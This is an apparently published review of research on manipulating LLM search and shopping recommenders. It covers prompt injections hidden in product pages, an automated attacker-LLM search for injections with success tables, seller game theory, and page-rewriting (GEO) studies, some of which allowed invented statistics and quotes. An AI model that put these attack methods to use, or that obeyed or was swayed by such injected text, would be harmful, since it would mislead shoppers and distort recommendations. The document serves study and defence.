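When the user asked for the best camera, an injection that described the product as the best camera to buy made it the only one mentioned in 36% of answers. Other wordings did so in 0% to 9%. Nestaas and colleagues link this to a finding by Wan, Wallace and Klein that models given conflicting sources often favour the text that most resembles the question.

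A model asked to name the best camera usually has no test results of its own, so it looks for text that answers the question. Listed specifications such as sensor size and battery life support an answer only indirectly, because the model must work out whether the figures are good. If the seller writes that it sells the best camera, that claim matches the request directly, and the model can repeat it almost word for word.

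These attacks do not override the user's request, so training a model to ignore commands in web pages would not solve the problem. Matching a page's wording to likely searches is also routine SEO, which is one reason Nestaas and colleagues doubt that every such attack should be called black-hat.

The claims in this test appeared inside injections, so the 36% shows that an echo helps an injection, but not how well a claim works by itself.

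### What determines an untouched ranking

How much a seller can gain from an attack depends on what determines the ranking without one. For *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) collected manufacturers' pages for 50 product categories, with eight brands in each. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite every page to describe each of the other brands' products, so that a Samsung tablet, for example, had the sales text of a tablet from Chuwi, a less famous maker. They then shuffled the names, pages and positions and asked several models to rank the products.

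For each of these factors they calculated an F-statistic, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. A value near 1 means the factor makes no difference. For example, if products placed early in the prompt rank much higher than those placed late, the value for position is large.

GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B relied heavily on the product's name, presumably because of what they had learned about brands in training. The page's content had very little influence on GPT-4 Turbo. The product's position was the dominant influence on Mixtral 8x22, with a median F-statistic of about 127. All the models tended to favour products that appeared earlier.

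Results varied widely between categories, which these averages don't show. When GPT-4 Turbo ranked tablets, Samsung's ranked well when paired with any page except Chuwi's, which lowered the rank of almost any brand. But in general, a little-known manufacturer could not expect a better description to help much with this model.

### An automated search for injections

Pfrommer and colleagues next tried to promote the lowest-ranked product in each category. They adapted a jailbreaking method in which one LLM writes attacks on another. The attacking model writes several injections. A program adds each one to the top of the product's page, runs the recommender twice on each version, and keeps the injections that give the product the best average rank. The attacking model then uses the results to write new variants. The search stops when the product averages first place or close to it. This method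 needs only the recommender's answers, so it also works with black-box access.

| Model | Average places gained in a list of eight | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76% |
| Sonar Large Online (Perplexity) | 2.89 | 54% |

Ordinary page content hardly affected GPT-4 Turbo's rankings, yet an injection on the page raised a product by five places. So the model was reading the pages, but it gave commands far more weight than descriptions. It was also easier to manipulate than the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo.

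For Perplexity's online model, Pfrommer and colleagues reused the injections they had found with GPT-4 Turbo. They hosted the altered pages on their own server and gave the model the addresses. The products rose by almost three places on average, so these injections transferred to a different company's system much better than most optimised strings do. However, each page repeated its injection 15 times so that the model would see it even if the system passed on only part of the text, and a platform could easily detect that much repetition.

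### When every seller attacks

If hidden instructions work, rivals will copy them. Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four listings and varied how many contained hidden instructions. They conclude that a seller gains by attacking however many others do, but that if all sellers attack, they all end up worse off than if none had. Sellers as a group lost most with Claude 3 Opus on Perplexity, which often refused to recommend anything once several pages contained hidden instructions.

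The gain to an individual seller is less certain than this conclusion suggests, because the charts don't define the changes in recommendation rate that they show. If each figure is the change for a seller who joins the attackers, joining on Bing raised that seller's rate by 32 percentage points when one rival was already attacking and by 28 points when two were. When all three rivals were attacking, joining lowered the rate by 16 points, so the last honest seller would do better not to attack. But if that last figure is the total loss from every seller attacking, it fits the authors' conclusion.

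A situation in which each party gains by attacking, but all lose when everyone attacks, is called a prisoner's dilemma. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models it with two sellers who share a market worth 1. An attack succeeds with probability p and costs c. If only one attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, the answers become so poor that the market shrinks to a fraction β of its value. A seller's expected payoffs are then:

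- neither attacks: 1/2
- only this seller attacks: 1/2 + p/2 − c
- only the rival attacks: (1 − p)/2
- both attack: 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c

The payoffs below use the invented values p = 0.6, c = 0.05 and β = 0.5, and each cell lists seller A's payoff first.

| | B stays honest | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A stays honest | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.75 |
| A attacks | 0.75, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.36 |

A should attack whether or not B does, because attacking earns A 0.75 instead of 0.50 if B is honest, and 0.36 instead of 0.20 if B attacks. The same is true for B. If both attack, they earn 0.36 each, instead of the 0.50 each would earn if both stayed honest. Of the 0.14 that each loses, 0.05 is the cost of the attack and 0.09 comes from the damage to the market.

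### Repeated play

Sellers meet in the same market again and again, so the fear of retaliation might keep them honest. Hu first considers a strategy called grim trigger, in which a seller stays honest until the other attacks, and from then on attacks forever. Whether this deters an attack depends on the discount factor δ, the value of a profit in the next round relative to the same profit now. Let R be the payoff when both are honest, T the payoff from attacking an honest rival, and Q the payoff when both attack. Honesty pays if

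R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δQ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − Q).

In the example, the threshold is 0.25/0.39, or about 0.64. A seller who values next round's profit at 64% or more of this round's should stay honest. Tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's previous move, punishes an attack less severely, so its threshold is higher, at 0.83.

One of Hu's results is that a defence that makes attacks less successful can also make them more tempting. With the same cost and market damage as before, the grim-trigger thresholds are:

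| Chance that an attack succeeds | Discount factor needed for honesty |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.58 |

A seller with a discount factor of 0.62 would stay honest if attacks always worked, because retaliation would ruin the market. If a filter cut the success rate to 60%, the same seller would attack, because the damage from the resulting conflict would shrink along with the immediate gain. Only a stronger filter would make the seller honest again. Raising the cost of an attack does not have this side effect. If the cost doubled to 0.10 at a success rate of 60%, the minimum discount factor for staying honest would fall from 0.64 to 0.51.

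Taken literally, these thresholds are easy to meet. If a round lasts a month, an ordinary firm values next month's profit at nearly 100% of this month's, so it should stay honest in every case above. The weak point is the assumption that sellers can see each other's attacks. Hu acknowledges that sellers usually see only rankings and traffic, and that this makes cooperation harder. Hidden text and attacks from third-party pages make cooperation even harder, because a seller cannot punish an attack without knowing who launched it.

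Larger markets are also less stable. Hu finds that honesty becomes easier to sustain once many sellers attack at once, since they split the gains, but the first attacker keeps the whole gain. With ten sellers, each earns 0.10 by staying honest, while a lone attacker can expect 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.59. Hu's formula overstates the payoff when all sellers attack, because it treats each seller's own attack as one of the successful ones. After correcting this, each of the ten would earn about 0.05 if all attacked, and the discount factor needed for honesty would rise to 0.91.

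The cost in these examples may be too high. Hu cites computing bills of about $15 to $450 for the experiments by Pfrommer and colleagues. If the relevant searches bring in $10,000 of profit per round, c lies between 0.0015 and 0.045. The estimates of p are weaker. Some come from average gains in rank, which are not probabilities of success, and some from StealthRank's original results, which retests did not match.

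### Disclosure and the limits of the 2024 tests

Nestaas and colleagues reported their findings to the affected companies in March 2024 and waited 90 days before publishing. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and changed Bing to make such attacks harder. The original results therefore apply to an earlier version of Bing, and nobody can repeat the experiments exactly.

In the product tests, the researchers also made sure that the model would read the manipulated page, either by naming it in the query or by supplying its address. The success rates therefore apply only to pages that reach the model. The tests of optimised strings had the same limit because, as *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) notes, the model received all the candidate products at once.

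### How newer models respond

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI agents buy from businesses, researchers put prompt injections in the business descriptions. The leading models mostly resisted, although Gemini 2.5 Flash was partly vulnerable to strongly worded injections. With other models, the injections often redirected all payments to the manipulator. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which injections had high success rates on models including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, and larger, more capable models were sometimes easier to manipulate. A model that is better at following instructions may also be more likely to follow injected ones.

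By 2026, the outcome depended strongly on the model's developer. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave models 40 Korean-language documents about wireless earbuds, four of them about a product from Edifier, a little-known brand. One of those four contained an injection meant to promote the product. The table shows how often the product reached the top two. In the "persuasion only" version, the altered document contained an enthusiastic story and an unfounded claim that the product was number one, but no instruction.

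| Model | Original documents | With injection | Document replaced by a Sennheiser review | Persuasion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% | not tested | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% | not tested | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 8% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 28% | 66% |

The injection helped the product with GPT-4o-mini and hurt it with the two larger Claude models. With the newer GPT-5.4, the manipulated product rose from 24% to 82%, but the document in that test was also three times as long.

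Paeng interprets the Claude results as a penalty on the whole brand. A simpler explanation for Sonnet 4.6's injection result is that the model ignored the injected document, since the product did exactly as well when a review of a Sennheiser product replaced that document. Opus 4.6 did more than ignore the document, because the injection left the product well below the 28% it achieved with the Sennheiser review. When Paeng required a verdict on each document, Opus detected the injection every time and usually wrote that it would judge the product on its merits, but it still recommended the product in only 4% of trials.

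This reaction changes the incentives in the prisoner's dilemma. A seller who hides an instruction on its own page loses sales with these models, so it has no reason to do so. But the seller could plant the same instruction in a document about a rival to make the model recommend the rival less often. Paeng raises this reverse attack as a technical possibility, not a proven threat. The seller would need to control a page about the rival that the engine retrieves, and the experiment did not include retrieval. The effect also varied by brand. When Paeng combined the injection with persuasive text and a longer document, Opus recommended Apple's earbuds 34 points less often, but the 14-point drop for Samsung's could have been due to chance.

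The strong effect of persuasion alone suggests that unsupported praise can sway a model that resists commands. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) compared the two more directly in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*. They saved the pages that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had found for travel and restaurant questions, then had an LLM edit one page up to 20 times to move a chosen business to first place. They kept the other pages and their order fixed. Some edits added visible instructions addressed to the model, while others added ordinary-looking claims, such as a ranked list with the business at the top.

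| Visible text added to the page | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.375 | 0.042 |
| Claims | 1.000 | 0.917 |

The scores are average gains in rank, where 1 is the largest possible gain. Visible instructions had almost no effect on Sonnet 5, but claims moved the business most or all of the way to the top. Without any edits, no target business reached first place in 160 runs, so chance does not explain the gains.

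Each score comes from only six trials, covering two questions, and counts the best result from up to 20 attempts. When Caville and colleagues replayed all the edits that had reached first place, including those using other techniques, the business came first again in 94% of runs on Haiku 4.5 and 58% on Sonnet 5. They supplied the pages directly, so they did not test whether a live search would return the edited page. But a filter that detects only instructions would miss the claims, which were the more effective edits on both models.

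## Rewriting pages to be cited more: the first study and its retests

A publisher can also influence an engine's answer openly, by rewriting the visible text of its own page. Aggarwal and colleagues proposed this in *GEO* (2023) to help website owners, who stood to lose visitors as engines began answering questions directly. They tested nine ways of rewriting a page and reported that the best raised the page's visibility by up to 40%. Martinez observes that people often repeat this figure as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. Later tests, which used newer models and restored the search stages that the first study left out, found much smaller gains and many losses.

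### Five search results, one of them rewritten

For each question, Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the text of the top five Google results and told it to answer from those pages alone, with a citation after every sentence. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite it, and generated the answer again with the other four pages unchanged. They sampled five answers each time to reduce the effect of chance.

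The 1,000 test questions came from a collection of 10,000 called GEO-bench, which is unrelated to the later benchmark of the same name by Nimase and colleagues. About 80% of the questions are requests for information, and only 10% concern transactions such as purchases. The study is therefore mostly about being cited as a source and only slightly about shopping.

### Position-adjusted word count

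An answer with citations has no simple ranking, so Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much of the answer each page supplied. Their main metric, position-adjusted word count, adds up the words in the sentences that cite a page and gives later sentences less weight:

visibility of a page = Σ (words in sentence × e^(−position of sentence / number of sentences)) / total words in the answer

The sum covers only the sentences that cite the page. If a sentence cites several pages, they split its words equally. A final step rescales the scores so that they add up to 100% across all pages.

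Suppose an answer has three sentences and cites pages A, B and C:

| Sentence (invented) | Words | Cites | Weight | Weighted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | A | 0.717 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 18 | A and B | 0.513 | 4.6 each |
| 3 | 20 | C | 0.368 | 7.4 |

Page A has 8.6 + 4.6 = 13.2 of the 25.2 weighted words, or 52%. B has 18% and C has 29%. By a plain word count, A and C would be almost level, at 42% and 40%, but C's sentence comes last and so loses nearly two-thirds of its weight.

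The metric does not take into account the meaning of the sentences. C would still get its 29% if the third sentence were a warning that C's coffee machine leaks. The shares always add up to 100%, so one page can gain only if others lose.

### Where the 40% comes from

| Rewrite | What it does | Share of answer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 19.3% | |
| Quotation addition | adds quotations | 27.2% | +41% |
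| Statistics addition | replaces qualitative statements with figures | 25.2% | +31% |
| Fluency optimisation | smooths the prose | 24.7% | +28% |
| Cite sources | adds references to outside sources | 24.6% | +27% |
| Technical terms | uses more specialist vocabulary | 22.7% | +18% |
| Easy-to-understand | simplifies the language | 22.0% | +14% |
| Authoritative | makes the tone more confident | 21.3% | +10% |
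| Unique words | uses rarer words | 20.5% | +6% |
| Keyword stuffing | adds words from the question | 17.7% | −8% |

The original page's share was close to 20%, as expected for a page picked at random from five. Adding quotations raised it by 7.9 percentage points, or 41% of the starting value. In a 150-word answer, about 41 words would be attributed to the page instead of 29. The study did not measure clicks, sales or the chance that a search would find the page.

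The loss from keyword stuffing is less certain than the gain from quotations. In a second table in the paper, which gives standard deviations, keyword stuffing and the original page both score 19.8%, while quotations score 27.1%. Keyword stuffing, a standard trick of early SEO, did not help in either table.

Aggarwal and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rate each citation on seven aspects, such as its relevance and how likely a user would be to click on it. Adding quotations again produced the largest gain, 28%. To test a commercial engine, they uploaded the pages for 200 questions to Perplexity as files. Adding quotations raised a page's share of the answer from 24.1% to 29.1%. Adding references raised the share to 26.8% but lowered the rating from 24.7 to 19.0. Perplexity did not have to find the pages itself, so this was another test of the last stage alone.

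In a further experiment, they rewrote all five pages at once and sorted the results by Google rank. When every page added references, the fifth-ranked page gained 115.1% and the first-ranked page lost 30.3%. Aggarwal and colleagues see in this a way for small sites to compete with large companies. But each percentage is relative to the page's own starting share, and a page that starts with very little can double its share and stay far behind. The starting shares below are invented:

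| Google rank | Share before (invented) | Reported change | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | −30.3% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 20% | +2.5% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 16% | +20.4% | 19.3% |
| 4 | 15% | +15.5% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 6% | +115.1% | 12.9% |

Adding quotations or statistics to every page also roughly doubled the fifth page's share. Smoother prose raised it by only 2%, and a more confident tone by only 6%. So low-ranked pages benefited mainly from rewrites that added evidence.

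### Permission to invent the evidence

The first version of *GEO* (2023) includes the rewriting prompts in an appendix. The statistics prompt instructs the model to add compelling figures, "even highly hypothetical", and notes that "addition of fake data is expected". The references prompt allows invented sources ("you may invent these sources") if they sound plausible and do not mislead the reader. It is hard for an invented source to meet both conditions. The quotations prompt instructs the model to add more quotations, "even though fake and artificial".

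The 2024 conference version omits the prompts and refers readers to the project's code repository. It says the added quotations and references come from credible sources, and it groups statistics addition with the methods that only improve the presentation of existing content. However, its table with standard deviations has the same figures as the one in the 2023 version, so at least those results appear to come from the prompts that allowed invention.

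In one printed example, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote a page about Swiss chocolate to credit a consumption figure to "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and the page's visibility rose by 132.4%. In another, it added a "staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to a page about robots and jobs, and visibility rose by 65.5%. The prompts supplied only the page itself, so the model had no other document from which to take either addition.

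The conference version calls these strategies "non-adversarial", in contrast to the optimised strings of Kumar and Lakkaraju. The term fits the technique, since the rewrites are readable, contain no hidden commands and require no access to a model's weights. But a seller who used the statistics prompt would publish made-up figures about a product, which would mislead shoppers in the same way as the false Pulitzer Prize in Xing and colleagues' optimised text.

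The objection does not apply to all nine methods. The fluency prompt tells the model to preserve the original information, and that rewrite still gained 28%. Real quotations might have worked as well as invented ones, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had no way to check them, but the study did not compare the two. Sellers who have real test results or expert praise can add them honestly, but others would have to invent them to get the same gain.

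Seer Interactive's *Generative Search Optimization*, a guide for marketers, includes a ready-made prompt for improving a page. This prompt, too, allows the user's model to invent sources.

### C-SEO Bench

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, used the original prompts to retest eight of the nine methods, all except keyword stuffing. They classified the methods as white-hat. Their test covered about 1,900 questions in six domains. Three were general web questions, news and debates, and the other three concerned products: Amazon listings, video games and books. For the product questions, GPT-4o-mini received up to ten product descriptions and had to recommend the best five.

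They measured how many places earlier the answer cited a page after the rewrite. They counted a method as effective in a domain only if it passed a significance test corrected for the number of methods tried. Without the correction, 54 tests at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false successes on average even if no method worked.

Only three of the 54 combinations passed, and all three used one of two methods that Puerto and colleagues had added to those from the first study. (The paper's text counts 54 combinations, but its results table has ten methods in six domains, which would make 60.) One of the two, called LLM guidance, puts a structured summary at the top of the page. It worked for Amazon listings and video games. The other, a general improvement of style and layout, worked for Amazon listings, with a gain of 0.18 places. Neither method's prompt asks for new quotations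 or statistics.

| Places gained with GPT-4o-mini | Amazon | Games | Books | Web | News | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Statistics | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.53 | −0.05 | −0.80 |
| Fluency | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.32 |
| Summary at the top | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Page moved to first in the prompt | 2.77 | 1.89 | 1.60 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 1.54 |

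The best method, the summary, left 61.0% of the Amazon products where they were, moved 26.2% up and moved 12.8% down. Adding statistics seems to have done real harm in the web and debate questions, but the significance test covered only improvements, so it could not confirm this. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the engine, no method produced a significant gain, and all ten made Amazon products rank lower on average.

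Position mattered far more than wording. Moving an Amazon listing to the top of the prompt gained it 2.77 places, almost eight times as much as the best rewrite. Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional SEO, which tries to raise a page in the search results, remains essential. Their experiment supports this only in part. It shows how much first place helps, but they put the page there by hand, and a seller would need another way to get there.

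### When more sellers adopt the same method

Puerto and colleagues also varied how many of the ten sellers used a method. The average gain fell steadily as more sellers used it, and approached zero when all ten did.

When all ten sellers adopt a method, their gains and losses cancel out, however well it works, because the places in a list of ten always add up to 55. If one product rises from sixth to fourth, two others must each drop a place. The gradual decline before that point is the informative result, because it shows that early adopters lose their advantage as others copy them.

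Puerto and colleagues contrast this with the prisoner's dilemma that Nestaas and colleagues found for hidden instructions, where sellers as a group end up worse off. The difference is smaller than it looks, because if a rewrite costs money and helps whoever adopts it, every seller has a reason to pay for one, even though sellers as a group gain nothing from the spending. Shoppers may fare better with rewrites than with hidden instructions, since clearer product descriptions could help them choose even if no seller gains.

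### Why the first two studies disagree

Puerto and colleagues say the two sets of results do not conflict, because word count and citation order measure different things. They also say the first study's scores fall when adjusted for position, which they take as a sign that the methods do not improve citation order. The figures do not support this inference, because the adjustment also lowers the original page's score. The score for quotations falls from 27.8% to 27.2% and the original page's score from 19.5% to 19.3%, so the relative gain is 43% before the adjustment and 41% after it.

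Their broader point about the metrics is sound. In the three-sentence example above, suppose a rewrite makes page C easier to quote, and the model writes 40 words about it instead of 20. C's share rises from 29% to 45%, a relative gain of about 55%, although the answer still cites it last. A shopping assistant could therefore say more about a coffee machine without recommending it more highly.

The metric is only part of the explanation, because gains also shrank in a retest that kept the original one. Liu and Xu (2026), in *Think Before Writing*, applied all nine methods to the first study's questions, with newer models writing the answers. In their main test, they placed an LLM-written advertising page beside the five search results. Every method made that page less visible on all three engines:

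| Engine | Original page | After the nine rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.34% | 10.92% to 12.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.89% | 4.62% to 5.62% |
| Qwen-plus | 5.20% | 2.75% to 3.72% |

Liu and Xu suggest that the advertising page was already fluent and well organised, so further rewriting only made it less natural. Their test on pages written by people supports this. In that test, the nine methods raised a page's share by an average of about 0.6 percentage points, from 18.72%. Adding statistics raised it by 2.33 points and adding quotations by 1.25. The relative gain from quotations was less than 7%, compared with 41% in the first study.

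Liu and Xu had an interest in showing that the older methods fall short, since they were proposing a replacement, FeatGEO, which writes a new page instead of editing the old one. It adjusts 13 settings, such as the density of statistics and the number of headings, tries each combination on the engine and keeps the best. This raised the page's share from 13.34% to 18.31% on GPT-4o-mini and nearly doubled it on Qwen-plus. Statistics and references contributed most. But one prompt has an LLM make up a plausible product or brand, and another asks for impressive statistics about it and "authentic-sounding quotes". The largest gains in this study, like those in the first, therefore relied on invented evidence.

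### SAGEO Arena and the missing search stages

All of these tests gave the model a fixed set of pages. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledged that they had not checked how their rewrites affect search rankings, but they thought a large effect unlikely because the rewrites don't change a site's links or domain name. Kim and colleagues tested this in SAGEO Arena, which runs the full search pipeline. For each of 2,700 queries, they chose one of the ten pages that reached the generator, rewrote it without seeing the query, put it back in the collection and ran the search again.

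Eight of the ten rewriting methods came from the first study. Another, AutoGEO, rewrites pages using rules learned from an engine's preferences. The table shows relative changes when only the body text was rewritten.

| Rewrite | In retriever's top 20 | In reranker's top 10 | Cited in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | −1% | −9% | −1% |
| Quotations | −1% | −10% | −7% |
| Statistics | −2% | −10% | −4% |
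| Technical terms | −14% | −20% | −6% |
| AutoGEO | −36% | −42% | −22% |
| Average of all ten | −9% | −16% | −6% |

The retrieval losses occurred because BM25 matches pages to the words of the query, and some rewrites replaced those words. One changed "sleeping" to "somnolence" and another changed "eating" to "alimentary routines", so a page about sleep matched a search for sleep less well. AutoGEO made pages much longer, so the matching words made up a smaller share of the text.

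AutoGEO also accounts for much of the average losses. Without it, they would be about 6% in the retriever's top twenty and 4% in citations. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with a dense retriever, which compares the meaning of texts instead of their exact words, the average loss in the top twenty shrank to 2%, as did AutoGEO's. A page that drops out of the top twenty can still reach the reranker, which receives the best 100 passages. The decisive cut-off is the reranker's top ten.

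The reranker tended to demote a page when a rewrite broadened its subject or moved the answer further down. Additions that directly addressed the question could raise a page's rank.

Shopping was the only one of the nine domains in which every method reduced citations. Kim and colleagues suggest that product pages are already well organised for customers, and that rewriting moves them away from the casual tone of queries such as "gift ideas for my friend". Puerto and colleagues, by contrast, found significant gains only for products, but those gains came from two methods they had devised themselves, and the product descriptions did not first have to be selected by a search.

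Rewriting the title, short description, headings and machine-readable data, which describe a page's content to search engines, worked better. Changing these parts alone raised presence in the top twenty by 22% and citations by 2%. The test bed may exaggerate the retrieval gain, because it gives each of these parts as much weight as a passage of body text, and commercial engines may weight them differently. A method that Kim and colleagues designed to suit each stage raised the citation rate from 50% to 58%. It puts key names and figures in the title and description, and opens the body with the main claim.

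### Gains at one stage, losses at another

Quotations are the best case for comparing the four studies, since they were the most successful rewrite in the first:

| Study | What it measured | Without quotations | With quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | share of answer, fixed pages | 19.3% | 27.2% |
| Liu and Xu, pages written by people | share of answer, fixed pages | 18.7% | 20.0% |
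| Puerto and colleagues, Amazon listings | citation order, fixed pages | | 0.06 places earlier |
| Kim and colleagues | chance of citation, full search | 50% | 47% |

Martinez uses the multiplied probabilities described earlier to explain why some findings are positive and others negative. Tests with fixed pages measure only the last factor, while SAGEO Arena measures retrieval and citation combined, so a rewrite can do well in a fixed-page test and badly in SAGEO Arena.

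SAGEO Arena's own averages appear to show this, but they could reflect either a modest gain or a small loss at the last stage. Before rewriting, all the chosen pages reached the generator, and it cited 50% of them. Afterwards, 84% reached it and it cited 47% of the original set, so the citation rate among pages that reached it was 47/84, or 56%, six points higher than before. But the pages that dropped out were probably weaker than the rest. If none of them would have been cited anyway, the remaining pages would have had a citation rate of 50/84, or 60%, without rewriting, and rewriting would have lowered that rate by about four points.

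The early gains seem to have disappeared because the advantage at the last stage shrank in later tests, and what remained was too small to make up for the losses in search. Search losses alone cannot explain the change. If quotations still raised a page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, a publisher would benefit overall as long as the page kept at least 71% of its chances of reaching the model (19.3/27.2). In SAGEO Arena, pages with added quotations kept 90%, which would mean an overall gain of about 27%. With Liu and Xu's smaller effect, the same 10% loss in search would mean an overall loss of about 4%. These figures combine different models and sets of pages, so they are only a rough guide.

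None of the four studies tested whether rewriting a page can make a search find it when it had previously missed it. Three fixed the set of candidate pages, and Kim and colleagues rewrote only pages already in the top ten. A little-known manufacturer whose page searches seldom find might gain more from better wording than these results suggest, or might gain nothing.

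## Rewriting product descriptions for AI shopping queries

Most research on rewriting measures how much of an answer comes from a page. A shopping assistant has the narrower task of choosing between similar products for someone with several requirements. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of that task, built from 7,151 Reddit requests for product advice, each matched with ten Amazon listings. A revised version of November 2026 has 13,746 requests. They average 59 words, compared with three or four in older collections of product searches. In one, a person asks for a phone case that will survive work in a lumber yard and still slide easily out of a pocket.

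The ranker orders the ten products. Another LLM, which doesn't see the shopper's request, then follows a prompt to rewrite one product's description, and the ranker orders the products again. The gain is the product's old rank minus its new rank.

Bagga and colleagues began with fifteen rewriting prompts based on common marketing ideas. Some asked for a confident tone, technical vocabulary or a list of frequently asked questions. Others were more extreme, such as turning the description into a short story without product details. In the 2025 version, with GPT-4o as the ranker, ten of the fifteen prompts either had no effect on a product's ranking or lowered it.

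### Letting a model improve the prompt

Bagga and colleagues then had an LLM improve each prompt. The LLM received the current prompt, the scores of earlier prompts, and the average gain and share of products that rose or fell across a batch of requests. It diagnosed weaknesses and wrote a new prompt, which the researchers tested the same way. The optimised prompts raised products by an average of 0.68 to 1.61 places in a list of ten.

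The fifteen prompts also became more alike. Most of the optimised versions instructed the rewriter to aim for a high rank, address what shoppers are likely to want, stress advantages over competitors and add outside evidence. Most also kept a requirement to stay factual. Bagga and colleagues take this similarity as a sign of a universally effective strategy. But the same LLM, told to act as a marketing expert, revised all fifteen prompts, so the similarity may partly reflect that model's tendencies. In the revised version, the similarity increased within the first few rounds and levelled off by the fourth.

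That version used five newer rankers and 2,000 test requests, and most of the gains disappeared.

| Ranker | Average places gained, fifteen starting prompts | Average places gained, fifteen optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −4.38 to −0.10 | −0.50 to +0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −4.42 to +0.02 | −0.64 to +0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −4.44 to +0.39 | −0.81 to +0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −4.23 to +0.18 | −0.38 to +0.32 |
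| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.35 to +0.74 | −0.42 to +0.67 |

Optimisation mostly helped bad prompts. The short-story prompt, the worst of the fifteen with every ranker, improved by about four places. But on Gemini and Llama, the best optimised prompt did no better than the best starting prompt. On GPT-5, even the largest gain was small enough to be due to chance.

Several things changed between the two versions, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. The rankers were newer, the optimiser had to succeed with several of them at once, and the ranking prompt now included, as a defence, an instruction to put products with misleading, manipulative or unrealistic descriptions near the bottom.

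The choice of rewriting model may matter more than the prompt. In samples of about 200 requests, GPT-5 rewrote descriptions using a one-sentence instruction to make them rank higher. The products rose nearly half a place when GPT-5 ranked them and about 0.8 places when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, more than with any of the optimised prompts on those rankers. GPT-5 shortened listings by about 14 words on average, while GPT-4.1 added about 170 words and did much worse. Across all the rewriters, however, length had no clear effect, and bullet points improved rank by about a quarter of a place.

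### The "Trick" prompt

One of the fifteen starting prompts, called "Trick", instructs the rewriter to use "subtle cues or keywords that are favored by LLMs in ranking tasks" without altering the facts. The other prompts describe text that might appeal to a shopper, but this one is aimed only at the ranker. A clearer layout could help both, but the prompt also allows phrases that raise a product's ranking without informing the shopper.

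Optimisation in 2025 removed the ban on altering facts. The improved "Trick" prompt asks for "factual clarity" instead, along with a sense of urgency and "subtle elements of social proof, such as testimonials or awards". At least twelve of the fifteen optimised prompts ask for testimonials, reviews, endorsements or awards, which none of the starting prompts did. When a description mentions no awards or happy customers, the rewriter must either ignore this request or make something up, because it receives only the description.

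In the revised version, the optimised "Trick" prompt allows only information from the original description and warns against sales language. Most of the other new prompts also forbid unsupported claims. The defence probably contributed to these restrictions, because a prompt that produced suspicious claims would now score badly. If so, a platform's instructions to its ranker can change what sellers learn from trial and error.

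Bagga and colleagues also had three volunteers compare 100 rewrites with the originals. The average rating was 91 on a scale from 0 (completely fabricated) to 100 (completely faithful). The test favoured a high score because the prompt used for these rewrites explicitly bans adding or inferring details. One of the paper's own examples, made with a different prompt, shows how easily a rewrite can add new claims. The original listing for shoe insoles promises shock absorption, but the rewrite says they reduce the impact on the buyer's knees and lower back.

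Bagga and colleagues conclude that, with the defence in place, gains come from genuine improvements in content, but their tests of 14 manipulative prompts only partly support this. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini flagged most of the resulting descriptions and usually moved the products down by one to four places. DeepSeek and Llama flagged more than half of the fabricated descriptions but still moved those products up by about 1.7 places on average. None of the five rankers flagged more than 18% of the descriptions produced by a prompt labelled "sycophancy", which gained between 0.4 and 1.0 places, more than the best optimised prompt achieved on any of them.

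### AutoGEO: rules learned from an engine's choices

E-GEO's optimiser receives data on how far products moved in the ranking, but not on what the ranker preferred about them. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) try to identify such preferences directly. Their method, AutoGEO, starts with answers that an engine has written from five web pages. For each answer, it takes the two pages with the largest difference in visibility and asks an LLM why the engine preferred the more visible one. Further prompts turn the explanations into short rules, merge duplicates and remove anything specific to one question. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rewrites pages according to the rules. Another version trains a small model to do the rewriting at less than 1% of the cost.

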